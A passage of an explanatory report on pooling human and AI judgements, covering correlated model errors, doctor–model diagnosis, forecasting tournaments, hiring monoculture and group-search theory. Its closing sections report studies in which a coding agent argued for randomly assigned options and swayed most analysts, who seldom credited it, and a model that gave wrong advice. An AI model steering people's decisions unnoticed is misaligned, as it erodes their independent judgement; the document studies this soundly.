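correlation of their errors < typical error of the better judge ÷ typical error of the worse judge

If a person and an AI are equally accurate, averaging their judgements improves on the AI alone whenever the correlation between their errors is below 1. If the AI's typical error is half the person's, the correlation has to be below 0.5 for the best weighted average to improve on the AI, and below −0.25 for a plain average to do so. So as an AI improves, a person's errors have to be less correlated with the AI's for the person's judgement to help.

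### How alike language models' mistakes are

Using models from different companies may not give a buyer independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the stored answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picking among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

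Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. One pair, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

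Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so even two people who had never met would share more mistakes than random picking predicts. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which matters just as much for a vote. Still, the link between accuracy and shared mistakes is bad news for anyone who plans to pool the best available models.

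Shared errors also make it less reliable to use one model to mark another's work. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge tended to overrate less accurate models because it accepted the wrong answers they shared.

Groups of different models nevertheless forecast better than copies of one model. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compared ways to divide five forecasts among five models, and the most accurate mix took two from one model and one each from three others. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different models became more accurate after they reviewed each other's forecasts, while three identical models did not.

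### Doctors and models in one pool

The most thorough test of pooling human and AI judgements comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had supplied 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were each asked for the five most likely diagnoses in the same cases.

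They pooled the lists in three steps:

1. Software matched each diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted together.
2. A diagnosis earned 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third, and so on.
3. The software multiplied the points by a weight for the source's past accuracy, which the researchers had estimated on separate cases, and added them up. Each model had its own weight, and all physicians shared one.

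If three equally weighted sources all ranked the same diagnosis second, it would score 1.5 and beat their three different first choices, which would score 1 point each. The method therefore works well when the sources agree on correct answers but make different errors. In medicine, wrong answers can vary widely because the vocabulary lists more than 83,000 disorders, whereas in a yes-or-no vote everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

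Four of the five models did better than the average physician. Even so, adding one physician improved every model, and adding a model improved both individual physicians and groups of them. One physician and one model together therefore showed synergy, meaning they did better than either alone. Adding physicians also improved the pool of all five models. Without physicians, that pool was better than any single model at including the right diagnosis in its top five, but its first choice was only about as good as the best model's.

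The physicians helped because they failed on different cases from the models. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians 55% to 65% of the time. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to agree on a first choice than two models were, a comparison with humans that the multiple-choice data lacks.

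These results are good evidence that the errors differed, because they come from thousands of cases and the researchers tested the pool on cases they had not used to set the weights. It is less clear how well the results apply to hospitals. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. Each source answered alone, so the study does not show what happens when a doctor sees the pooled list before deciding.

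The models date from 2023 and 2024, and adding physicians helped the best of them least. A current model would probably leave physicians fewer errors to correct, but these data can't show how many.

Outside medicine, too, groups that mix people and AI models have outperformed groups of only people or only models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts that found this in groups of 2 to 16 members. The people were individually less accurate than the models, but their judgements varied more.

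### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is a way to test people against recent AI, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made and new questions arrive every season. The platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots, programs that combine language models with news searches, predict events such as a company's sales or a stock market filing. Ten experienced forecasters, the Pros, answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus pools the forecasts on each side. The table shows how the top ten bots scored against the Pros, where 0 is a tie and a negative number means that the Pros did better. The figures are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

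| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The 2026 gaps could easily be due to chance. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring, on 99 questions. In another contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to both humans and AI, an AI won for the first time in September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers them close, though he works with a company that builds forecasting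 AI.

Pooling helped the bots when teams were small. In the spring tournament the top bot scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten scored around −2, although the differences between those sizes were mostly noise. Teams of 30 or more were clearly worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. After the first few, each added bot was weaker than the last and apparently added more error than it cancelled. Some bot makers already choose models whose errors differ. The best open-source bot in the spring took the median of several models and included xAI's Grok because its errors correlated weakly with the others'.

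These scores don't show whether adding people still improves the best AI forecasts, because the tournaments compared a team of Pros with a team of bots. The direct test would be to add a third team that combined both. If the two sides are equally accurate and unbiased, then by the variance formula, averaging their forecasts would multiply the squared error by (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the squared error by a quarter, and a correlation of 0.9 would cut it by only 5%.

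The existing direct tests disagree, and most used weaker AI. In a 2024 study that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also describes, models became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast. Byun and Wilder instead added a model's forecasts to human ones. On ForecastBench, after they had corrected the human forecasts for systematic error, adding the model's forecasts left the mean squared error unchanged at 0.154.

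*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no gain from including people. It compared how well human experts and 20 language models predicted the success of new business ventures. Combining the best expert's predictions with those of the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a lower score than Gemini's alone, and so did every larger pool. Gemini's score is a demanding standard, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results, and a top score usually reflects luck as well as skill. Someone who had to choose a model beforehand might have found a pool safer.

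People may also contribute most when they can respond to each other. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared the average forecast of several language models with a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price moves as they learn. The models' squared error was about twice the market's. An earlier study had found that a crowd of models matched a human crowd, but those people were volunteers who each gave one forecast and never interacted. By the condition for weighted pools, adding a crowd with twice the market's squared error can still improve on the market alone if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.7. A market this accurate is also well worth adding to a pool of models.

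On this evidence, strong human forecasters probably still improve the best AI forecasts a little, because they are about as accurate as the AI and unlikely to make identical errors. Typical forecasters probably add nothing. Whether the small improvement justifies paying ten professionals depends on how important the forecast is.

### When every firm uses the same system

Separate decisions can work like a pool even when nobody combines them. For example, one employer may hire an applicant whom another underrated. If every employer in a city screens applicants with the same program, an applicant whom it underrates loses that second chance. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms can do worse collectively with a shared program than with separate human evaluators, even if the program is more accurate than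 any of them.

In a small example with invented numbers, two firms each hire one of three applicants, one strong and two ordinary. A coin toss decides which firm picks first, and each firm hires its highest-ranked applicant still available. A program that both firms can buy ranks the strong applicant first 75% of the time, second 10% and last 15%. Each firm's own interviewer ranks the strong applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, and the two interviewers err independently.

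If both firms use the program, the first to choose hires the strong applicant 75% of the time. The second firm works from the same ranking, so it hires the strong applicant only in the 10% of cases where the program ranked them second. One of the two firms therefore hires the strong applicant 85% of the time. If both use interviewers, the first firm hires the strong applicant 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, a different interviewer at the second firm compares the strong applicant with the one ordinary applicant left, and prefers the strong one 70% of the time. That adds 28 percentage points, for a total of 88%.

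Each firm still has a reason to buy the program. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant, averaged over the cases where it goes first and where it goes second.

| | Rival uses its interviewer | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its interviewer | 44% | 38.75% |
| Firm uses the program | 53.5% | 42.5% |

The program is the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does, so both buy it and end up with 42.5% instead of 44%. But if the program ranked the strong applicant first 90% of the time, both firms would do better using it than using their interviewers.

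Kim and colleagues looked for the effect in a simulated job market where 20 language models rated real CVs and job descriptions. They first assumed that each firm interviews the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random and independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used various language models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

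In a fuller version, each firm could hire one person and applicants could choose between offers. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the fewest of the best-rated applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. They hired the most when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix, so accuracy mattered more than variety in that comparison. Applicants who found jobs got firms they liked better when all firms used a single model, because several firms wanted the same people, who could then choose between them.

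The simulation included no human recruiters, so it does not test whether weaker but more varied human judges would have served the firms better. A firm could not easily tell from its own records either. In the example, any firm that compared its program with its interviewer would find that the program did better. Only someone who examined several firms' decisions together would notice the loss. Kim and colleagues point out that although New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, little research has examined how rejections overlap between firms.

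## When individual bias and noise help a group search

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions offset each other, but the errors themselves do no good. If two people guess 90 and 110 for something that weighs 100, their average is correct, but it would also be correct if both had guessed 100. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that certain groups succeed because of their members' flaws and would do worse without those flaws. If that is true, it could be a reason to keep fallible people in a decision alongside a more accurate AI.

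### Mandevillian intelligence

Bernard Mandeville argued in the early eighteenth century that private vices such as greed and vanity could make a whole society prosper. *Mandevillian intelligence* (Smart, 2017) applies the idea to thinking. The term refers to collective success that individual cognitive shortcomings help to produce. These shortcomings can be biases, limits such as a poor memory, or traits such as dogmatism, but they must be a real handicap to the person who has them. Smart does not claim that every shortcoming helps, or that groups need shortcomings to be intelligent.

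A mandevillian group would do worse if none of its members had the flaw, which distinguishes it from a group whose errors merely cancel out. If two people guess 90 and 110 when the true value is 100, their average is correct, and it would still be correct if both guessed accurately. The comparison has to remove the error from everyone, because correcting only the low guess would move the average from 100 to 105.

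Smart explains how this could happen by treating group thinking as a search among possible solutions. A group has to divide its effort between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. If word of the first decent option spreads quickly and everyone acts on it, the group may settle on that option and never find a better one. A member who distrusts the others, copies them badly or refuses to change their mind makes the group slower to settle.

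### Stubbornness and rival hypotheses

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem with simulated scientists who learn about a method only if somebody is using it. In a simplified example, three doctors know that an old treatment cures 50% of patients. A new one cures 60%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 60% or 40%. Each round, every doctor gives ten patients whichever treatment currently looks better to them, then tells their contacts the results. By Bayes' rule, each cure with the new treatment multiplies a doctor's odds that it is the better one by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

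The first doctor starts with odds of 1.2 to 1 in favour of the new treatment, the second with 2 to 1 and the third with 4 to 1, so all three try it. In the first round the first doctor is unlucky and cures only three of ten patients, while the others cure five each. (A treatment that works 60% of the time cures three or fewer out of ten about once in 18 tries.) Three cures and seven failures divide the first doctor's odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5.

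If all three doctors talk to each other, even the third doctor's odds fall to 0.8. They all go back to the old treatment, and because nobody uses the new one, they get no further evidence that could correct the mistake.

Now suppose that the first and third doctors both talk to the second but not to each other. The third doctor never hears the bad result and keeps using the new treatment. The table shows each doctor's odds if every later round with the new treatment brings six cures. A doctor with odds above 1 uses it in the next round.

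| After round | First doctor | Second doctor | Third doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 10 | 103 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 51 | 519 |

The third doctor's results win back the second, whose results then win back the first.

Stubbornness can have the same effect. Suppose all three doctors talk to each other, but the third starts with odds of 10 to 1. The bad round reduces these to 2 to 1, so the third doctor keeps using the new treatment and everyone sees the results. The other two return to it after the third round, two rounds sooner than the first doctor did in the sparser network. The stubborn doctor is right in this example, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because a community with stubborn believers on both sides will keep testing both options, whichever is better.

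The group needs what Zollman calls transient diversity, in which different people pursue different options for a while and then converge. A page by Concept Cartography, *transient diversity*, quotes his warning about combining sparse communication with extreme opinions: "Both together make the diversity too stable". A doctor who starts at 100 to 1 against the new treatment needs two rounds to be persuaded if three colleagues report six cures each, but six rounds if only one does. Two such doctors who hear only from each other will never try the treatment.

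In a model of this kind, described in lecture slides from ICTS (2025), a group that agrees on the known option never changes its choice, because that option produces no new evidence. But if the group agrees on the uncertain option, it keeps producing evidence, so bad luck can still overturn the agreement, although this becomes less and less likely.

The historical evidence is weaker than the simulations. Zollman's example was research on stomach ulcers. In the usual account, Eddy Palmer's influential 1954 study of 1,180 people found no bacteria in the stomach. Palmer had used an unsuitable stain, but researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analysed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found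 that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Early bacterial findings had failed to replicate, and treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Palmer's study therefore can't have been the main reason researchers abandoned the hypothesis, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example of too much communication harming science.

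### One-sided arguers

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and assess other people's attempts at persuasion. Their argumentative theory would explain why people look mainly for arguments on their own side and are lazy about checking them, but are much more demanding when somebody else is arguing. This tendency to favour one's own side, called myside bias, makes a solitary thinker overconfident, but Mercier and Sperber argue that it divides the work efficiently in a discussion.

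Suppose two radiologists are listing reasons for and against buying an AI program, and each has time to find six. If both are even-handed, they may find the same three obvious reasons on each side, for a total of six. If one wants the program and the other opposes it, each can find six reasons for their own side, for a total of twelve. Each then has a motive to look for flaws in the other's list. This helps only if the two disagree at the start and someone is willing to give way to the better argument.

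Results from a well-known logic puzzle give some support. People see four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, and are asked which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, but the 4 can only confirm the rule, not refute it. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone got the answer right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

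If 9% of individuals can solve the puzzle, only about 40% of such groups would contain a solver before the discussion. So the discussion must often have produced an answer that no member had at the start. But the experiment doesn't show that bias helped, because Moshman and Geil did not compare biased groups with even-handed ones. The puzzle also has an answer that people accept once somebody explains it, which is rarely true of medical or political disputes.

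Simulations of biased groups have had mixed results. The philosophers Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor found that groups with a mild tendency to ignore unwelcome evidence reached the right answer more often than unbiased groups, while a strong tendency split the group into camps. In a different model, where some members were more biased than others, bias generally made groups less accurate. It helped only when the members who were right at the start were also the most biased.

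Courts get one-sided arguments without relying on anyone's natural bias. Prosecutors and defence lawyers argue the side they are assigned, and a judge or jury that is supposed to be impartial decides the case. The two radiologists could do the same by tossing a coin to decide which of them argues against the program.

### Random moves in a colouring game

A group can also get stuck when everyone behaves sensibly and nobody is biased. For example, suppose four people in a row must each choose red or blue so that no neighbours match, and they start with red, blue, blue, red. The middle two clash, but if either switches, they will clash with their other neighbour instead. Nobody can reduce the number of clashes by changing colour. If the first person makes an apparently foolish switch to blue, there are two clashes, but the second person can now remove both by switching to red. The row is then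 blue, red, blue, red, with no clashes.

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether random moves free real groups from such traps. They recruited 4,000 people online and placed them in networks with 20 positions. Each player could pick any of three colours at any time and saw only the colours of their direct neighbours. Every network had at least one solution. The group had five minutes to find one, and everyone earned a larger bonus the sooner the group succeeded.

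In some games, bots replaced three of the players without the other players being told. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot could switch to the colour least common among its neighbours. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis put the bots in the best-connected positions, the least-connected positions, or random ones. The table, based on the supplement *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, shows the share of games solved and the median time for each arrangement, counting unsolved games as 300 seconds. Groups without bots solved 67% of their games, with a median time of 232 seconds.

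| Position of the bots | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected | 60%, 171 s | 85%, 103 s | 50%, 298 s |
| Least-connected | 50%, 267 s | 65%, 159 s | 70%, 71 s |
| Chosen at random | 45%, 300 s | 55%, 269 s | 50%, 297 s |

Of the nine arrangements, only the one with slightly random bots in the best-connected positions was significantly faster than people alone, cutting the median time by 56% (P = 0.015). These bots helped most in networks with few solutions. In seven of the nine arrangements, groups with bots solved a smaller share of their games than groups without them, though with 20 games per arrangement, most of these differences could be due to chance.

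One good result out of nine could be luck. If none of the bots had any effect and the nine tests were independent, at least one would look this good about 13% of the time. However, an overall test found differences between the conditions (P = 0.024), and the result for the successful bots became stronger after adjustment for how hard each network was (P = 0.005). The benefit is probably real, but another experiment is needed to confirm it.

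The bots' effect on the human players also suggests that the improvement was not just luck. Bots that never moved at random reduced the number of clashes, but the clashes that nobody could resolve alone lasted longer. Bots that moved at random 30% of the time helped the group resolve those clashes but created more clashes overall. Only bots that moved at random 10% of the time and held central positions improved both. They also made the best-connected people more willing to try locally bad moves and people at the edges less willing. Even people with no direct link to a bot resolved clashes with each other sooner.

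Players were less satisfied with neighbours who behaved more randomly, and preferred bots that never did. In a further experiment, 340 people knew which of their neighbours were bots. Their groups took longer, at 153 seconds, than groups with hidden bots, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

People also made such moves in the all-human games, where players who already had the best colour available switched to a worse one at about 4% of their opportunities. Groups solved the most games when their best-connected members did this occasionally, rather than hardly ever or often. This is a correlation across 30 games, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment with bots.

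### Hong and Page's theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for variety in problem solving is a theorem that Scott Page published with the economist Lu Hong in 2004. People often summarise it as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, a group works like a relay. One member improves a solution as far as they can and hands it to the next, until nobody can improve it further. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

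1. No solver ever makes a solution worse, and each stops at a point that they can't improve on.
2. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
3. For any solution short of the best, at least one kind of solver in the population can improve it.
4. One kind of solver has the highest average score when working alone.

If the population and the groups are both large enough, a randomly chosen group will almost surely do better than an equally large group of the best individual performers.

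A small example shows why. There are four possible solutions, worth 40, 60, 80 and 100, and two kinds of solver in equal numbers.

| Starting solution | Where solver A stops | Where solver B stops |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 95 | 75 |

A is a much better solver than B alone. In a large population, the best performers are all As. A group of them gets stuck at 80 whenever a single A would, so it averages 95 regardless of size. A group with at least one A and one B always reaches 100. Groups of three picked at random sometimes contain only one kind of solver, but still average 96.25. Random pairs average only 92.5, so random groups have to be large enough to outperform a group of As.

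In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson severely criticised Hong and Page's theorem. She found a mistake in the proof, which ignores the possibility that two solutions are equally good. One solver might then move the group from the first to the second and another might move it back, indefinitely, without the group ever reaching the best solution. She also argued that the theorem is trivial once repaired. It assumes that somebody can always improve on the current solution, so a large enough random group is bound to contain that person, while the "best" group consists of copies of one solver. In Hong and Page's simulation, random groups also beat the top performers by about two points out of 100. Thompson attributed this to randomness and thought nobody should draw conclusions about human diversity from it.

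Assuming that no two solutions have the same value easily fixes the mistake. The philosopher Daniel Singer has replied to the point about randomness, arguing that the random groups succeeded because they were diverse, regardless of how they became diverse. The small example supports him, since deliberately picking one A and one B would work better than picking at random.

Thompson's objection to the interpretation is harder to answer. Real experts are seldom copies of each other, and nothing guarantees that a random group contains somebody who can solve a hard problem in, say, brain surgery. The original simulation assigned the solutions' values at random, which left little regularity for experts to exploit. In 2019 Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation on problems with more regularity, where a good method for one part of the problem also works nearby, and found that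 groups of the best performers could beat random ones.

The theorem is also not an example of mandevillian intelligence, although people often cite it in the same discussions. Solver B helps the group because it can improve the solution worth 80. Its failures at 40 and 60 contribute nothing, and the group would do just as well without them. The theorem supports bringing together people with different skills, which is much less surprising than keeping people for their mistakes.

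### When flaws stop helping

Slowing the spread of information helps with some tasks but not others. Smart describes an experiment by Winter Mason and colleagues in which networked groups searched for the number between 0 and 100 with the highest hidden score. When scores rose steadily towards a single peak, groups did better if information spread quickly, because every improvement led towards the answer. When there were several peaks, groups did better in networks that slowed the information somewhat. When the highest peak was narrow and easy to miss, the slowest network did best. In computer simulations by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, closely connected groups did better at first, but sparsely connected groups eventually overtook them, so a group with little time may be right to copy the best answer it has.

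Other evidence that individual flaws can help a group is fragile. In a simulation of a shared search for items that kept changing location, forgetful agents seemed to find more than agents with good memories. But Smart notes that this result appeared only after the researchers removed 17% of the high-performing agents as outliers. When those agents were included, the agents that forgot least found the most.

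For a group to benefit from a flaw, usually only some of its members need to have it. In the book chapter *Mandevillian Intelligence*, Smart makes this point about dogmatism and adds that whether a trait counts as a vice can depend on whether one is judging the person or the group. Conversely, some traits serve an individual well but can harm the group when too many members have them. The philosophers Mandi Astola, Steven Bland and Mark Alfano call these mandevillian vices.

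Their clearest example is sensible deference. By Condorcet's formula, if 11 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 75% of the time. A person who wants to be accurate therefore does better to copy the majority than to rely on their own judgement. But if ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Each person who defers gains accuracy but takes an independent opinion away from the group.

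Benoît de Courson and colleagues simulated a population whose members could gather their own information or follow others. When agents valued only accuracy, those who gathered their own information died out and the crowd lost its advantage. A modest reward for attracting followers allowed a minority of independent agents to survive, which benefited everyone, but they died out again when the reward was too strong.

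Open-mindedness also suits some roles better than others. A lawyer who keeps conceding points to the other side gives the judge a weaker case to consider, while a chief executive who has already decided discourages advisers from disagreeing. Astola, Bland and Alfano therefore recommend dividing the roles between people. They recognise that this can be unfair, because a society may push the less rewarding roles onto people who already have less power. The harm from a useful flaw also falls mainly on the person who has it. A scientist who spends a career on a failed hypothesis may help the field rule it out but will probably get little credit.

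### Whether the variety has to come from people

In the colouring game, the useful errors came from bots running a few lines of code. Shirado and Christakis chose how often the bots moved at random and where to place them in the network, which they could not have controlled as precisely with careless people. Human players still solved most of the puzzle, but randomness may also help groups without any people. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) reports this benefit for artificial agents working on the same kind of problem.

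The other mechanisms also have substitutes. Smart says in a footnote that incentives or restricted access to information could have the same effect as the flaws. A research funder can reserve some of its money for unpopular hypotheses. A developer can assign AI agents to opposite sides of an argument, or keep them from seeing each other's answers until late in the search. So a group that needs variety does not necessarily need fallible humans, and anyone who chooses human error over other sources of variety has to show that it is better.

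There is a case for human judgement over random moves as a way of exploring. Random moves can only reach options that are already available, and they rarely find the right one among many. A bot in the colouring game had only three colours to pick from, so it would eventually find the right one, but a doctor choosing at random among thousands of diseases almost never would. The physicians in Zöller and colleagues' study often named a diagnosis that a language model had missed, because they drew on knowledge that the model lacked or had failed to use. Asking the model again is a poor substitute. If it gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts, 20 attempts will include it only 2% of the time.

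Random moves also give no indication of when to stop. The stubborn doctor who keeps using an unpopular treatment may have a reason, such as a group of patients in whom it works well, and can tell colleagues what would count against that reason so they can test it. A bot that departs from the best-looking option 10% of the time will keep doing so after the group has found the answer, unless somebody programs it to stop. People can also question whether the group is solving the right problem, which random moves within the rules can't help with.

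These advantages come from knowledge and reasons, and only partly from fallibility. A second AI with different training might supply some of them, so how much people add may depend on how varied the rest of the group already is. Huang, in *Landscapes and Bandits*, found in a simulation that demographic diversity helped most when group members all solved problems in the same way, and less as their methods became more varied. If the same holds for groups of people and AI, a person adds more to a group of near-identical AI agents than to one whose agents already work differently.

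## How AI advice changes human judgement and skill

People add most to a group of AI agents when they reach a different answer in cases where the agents are wrong. They do this less often after seeing the AI's answer. After months of working with AI, they may also lose some of the skill needed to do so.

### What an independent check is worth

Suppose the imaginary radiologist and program are each right on 80 of 100 scans, and their errors are independent. If they read separately, they agree on 68 scans and are right on 64 of those, so an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time. Of the program's 20 mistakes, 16 lead to a disagreement that somebody can look into.

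Now suppose the radiologist sees the program's mark first and adopts its answer in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, without being able to tell when the program is right. The two now agree on 84 scans and are right on 72 of them, so an answer they agree on has only an 86% chance of being right. Just 8 of the program's 20 mistakes still lead to a disagreement.

The radiologist is still right on 80 scans, because adopting the program's answers corrected as many mistakes as it caused. A hospital that tracked only the radiologist's accuracy would notice no change, although half of the warnings about the program's mistakes have disappeared. (Shi and colleagues' raters, who corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they had its help, may be a real example.)

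### When following the AI is reasonable

Even a sensible person will sometimes show automation bias, accepting wrong advice where their own judgement would have been right. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and the AI's errors are independent of the person's. A person who always follows the AI will then replace a right answer with a wrong one in 7 cases out of 100, and a wrong answer with a right one in 27. If they cannot tell the two kinds of case apart, following the AI every time is the best they can do.

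Doctors who follow a program's wrong advice have trusted it too much only if something they knew at the time should have warned them. A radiologist who reports a tumour because the program marked a patch has made an avoidable mistake if she knew the patch was an old surgical scar, but was unlucky if she didn't. Researchers therefore can't identify excessive trust from a list of such errors alone, because they need to know what each doctor knew as well as what the right answer was.

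### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

When a decision has no single right answer, nobody can say whether following the AI was a mistake, but researchers can still measure how much the AI's preference affects the outcome. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, published on 27 October 2026, describes a randomised trial that measured this effect. Fifty professional analysts evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and then recommended whether the cooperative should extend the programme.

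Each analyst had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes some of them. Analysts could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. They could compare results after adjusting for other differences between the farms, or compare how much the results had changed over time. They also chose which farms to include and how to weight the data.

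For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. The agent then made the best honest case it could for that option. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, it was not allowed to misrepresent the data and had to change its position if the evidence went against it.

In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that analysts took the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%. Analysts chose a given option about 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The agent's influence was strong on all four choices. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives rates of agreement from 81% on which farms to include to 92% on the measure of success.

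Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for the other option, and they switched in 60% of those cases. When the agent supported the option they had already chosen, they switched in 6% of cases, which gives an idea of how often people change their minds anyway.

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up intellectual autonomy. That is a fair defence of each analyst, but a coin toss decided which argument they heard, and most would probably have chosen the other option if it had landed the other way. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of which option they would have preferred on their own.

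This is a bigger problem when many teams use the same agent. Suppose ten teams face a choice on which independent analysts would split evenly. If the teams work independently, at least eight will make the same choice about 11% of the time. If they all use an agent that prefers one option, and each team has an 86% chance of following it, that figure rises to about 85%. A reader who treated the ten results as independent would mistake the agent's influence for independent agreement.

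The agent had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, and the evidence for a direct effect is weak. A coin toss again decided which side the agent took. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. In the main analysis, which adjusted for some of the analysts' characteristics, the effect was 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid notes that the test was one-tailed, so it counted only effects in the expected direction, and a two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value.

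Obozrevatel reports the researchers' explanation that by this stage the analysts had a calculated result to compare with the cooperative's target, a productivity gain of 3–4%. But that result depended on the four earlier choices, which the agent had largely decided. Among analysts who recommended either extending or ending the programme, the agent's preferences on those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. The agent may therefore have affected the recommendation mostly through the calculated result. Another trial is needed to confirm this, because there were few analysts and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

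When analysts were later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these people about as much as those who gave it more of the credit. An employer therefore can't tell whether staff are exercising their own judgement just by asking them.

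The trial's main limitation is that the researchers told the agents to advocate. They gave the agents strong preferences to make the effect measurable, and they chose questions on which both options were defensible, which probably made the analysts easier to persuade. An ordinary assistant might describe both options or have no clear preference. Random assignment makes it very likely that the agents' advocacy changed the analysts' choices, but the 86% is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary work. The trial also covered only one task in one profession, with one model, Claude Opus 4.8.

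The study also cannot show whether the analysts would have done better work without an agent. Mediafax reports that another 11 analysts chose to work without one. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 analysts with an agent, and 6 of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50. But the 11 had less experience on average, which may explain the differences.

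### Deliberately wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on what happens when AI gives wrong advice on questions that have a right answer. Everyone was asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Randomly chosen participants had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

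In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Participants had to ask for the advice except in experiment 4, where it appeared automatically. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer and the share they got right. The researchers did not report the share of right answers in the first two experiments.

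| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
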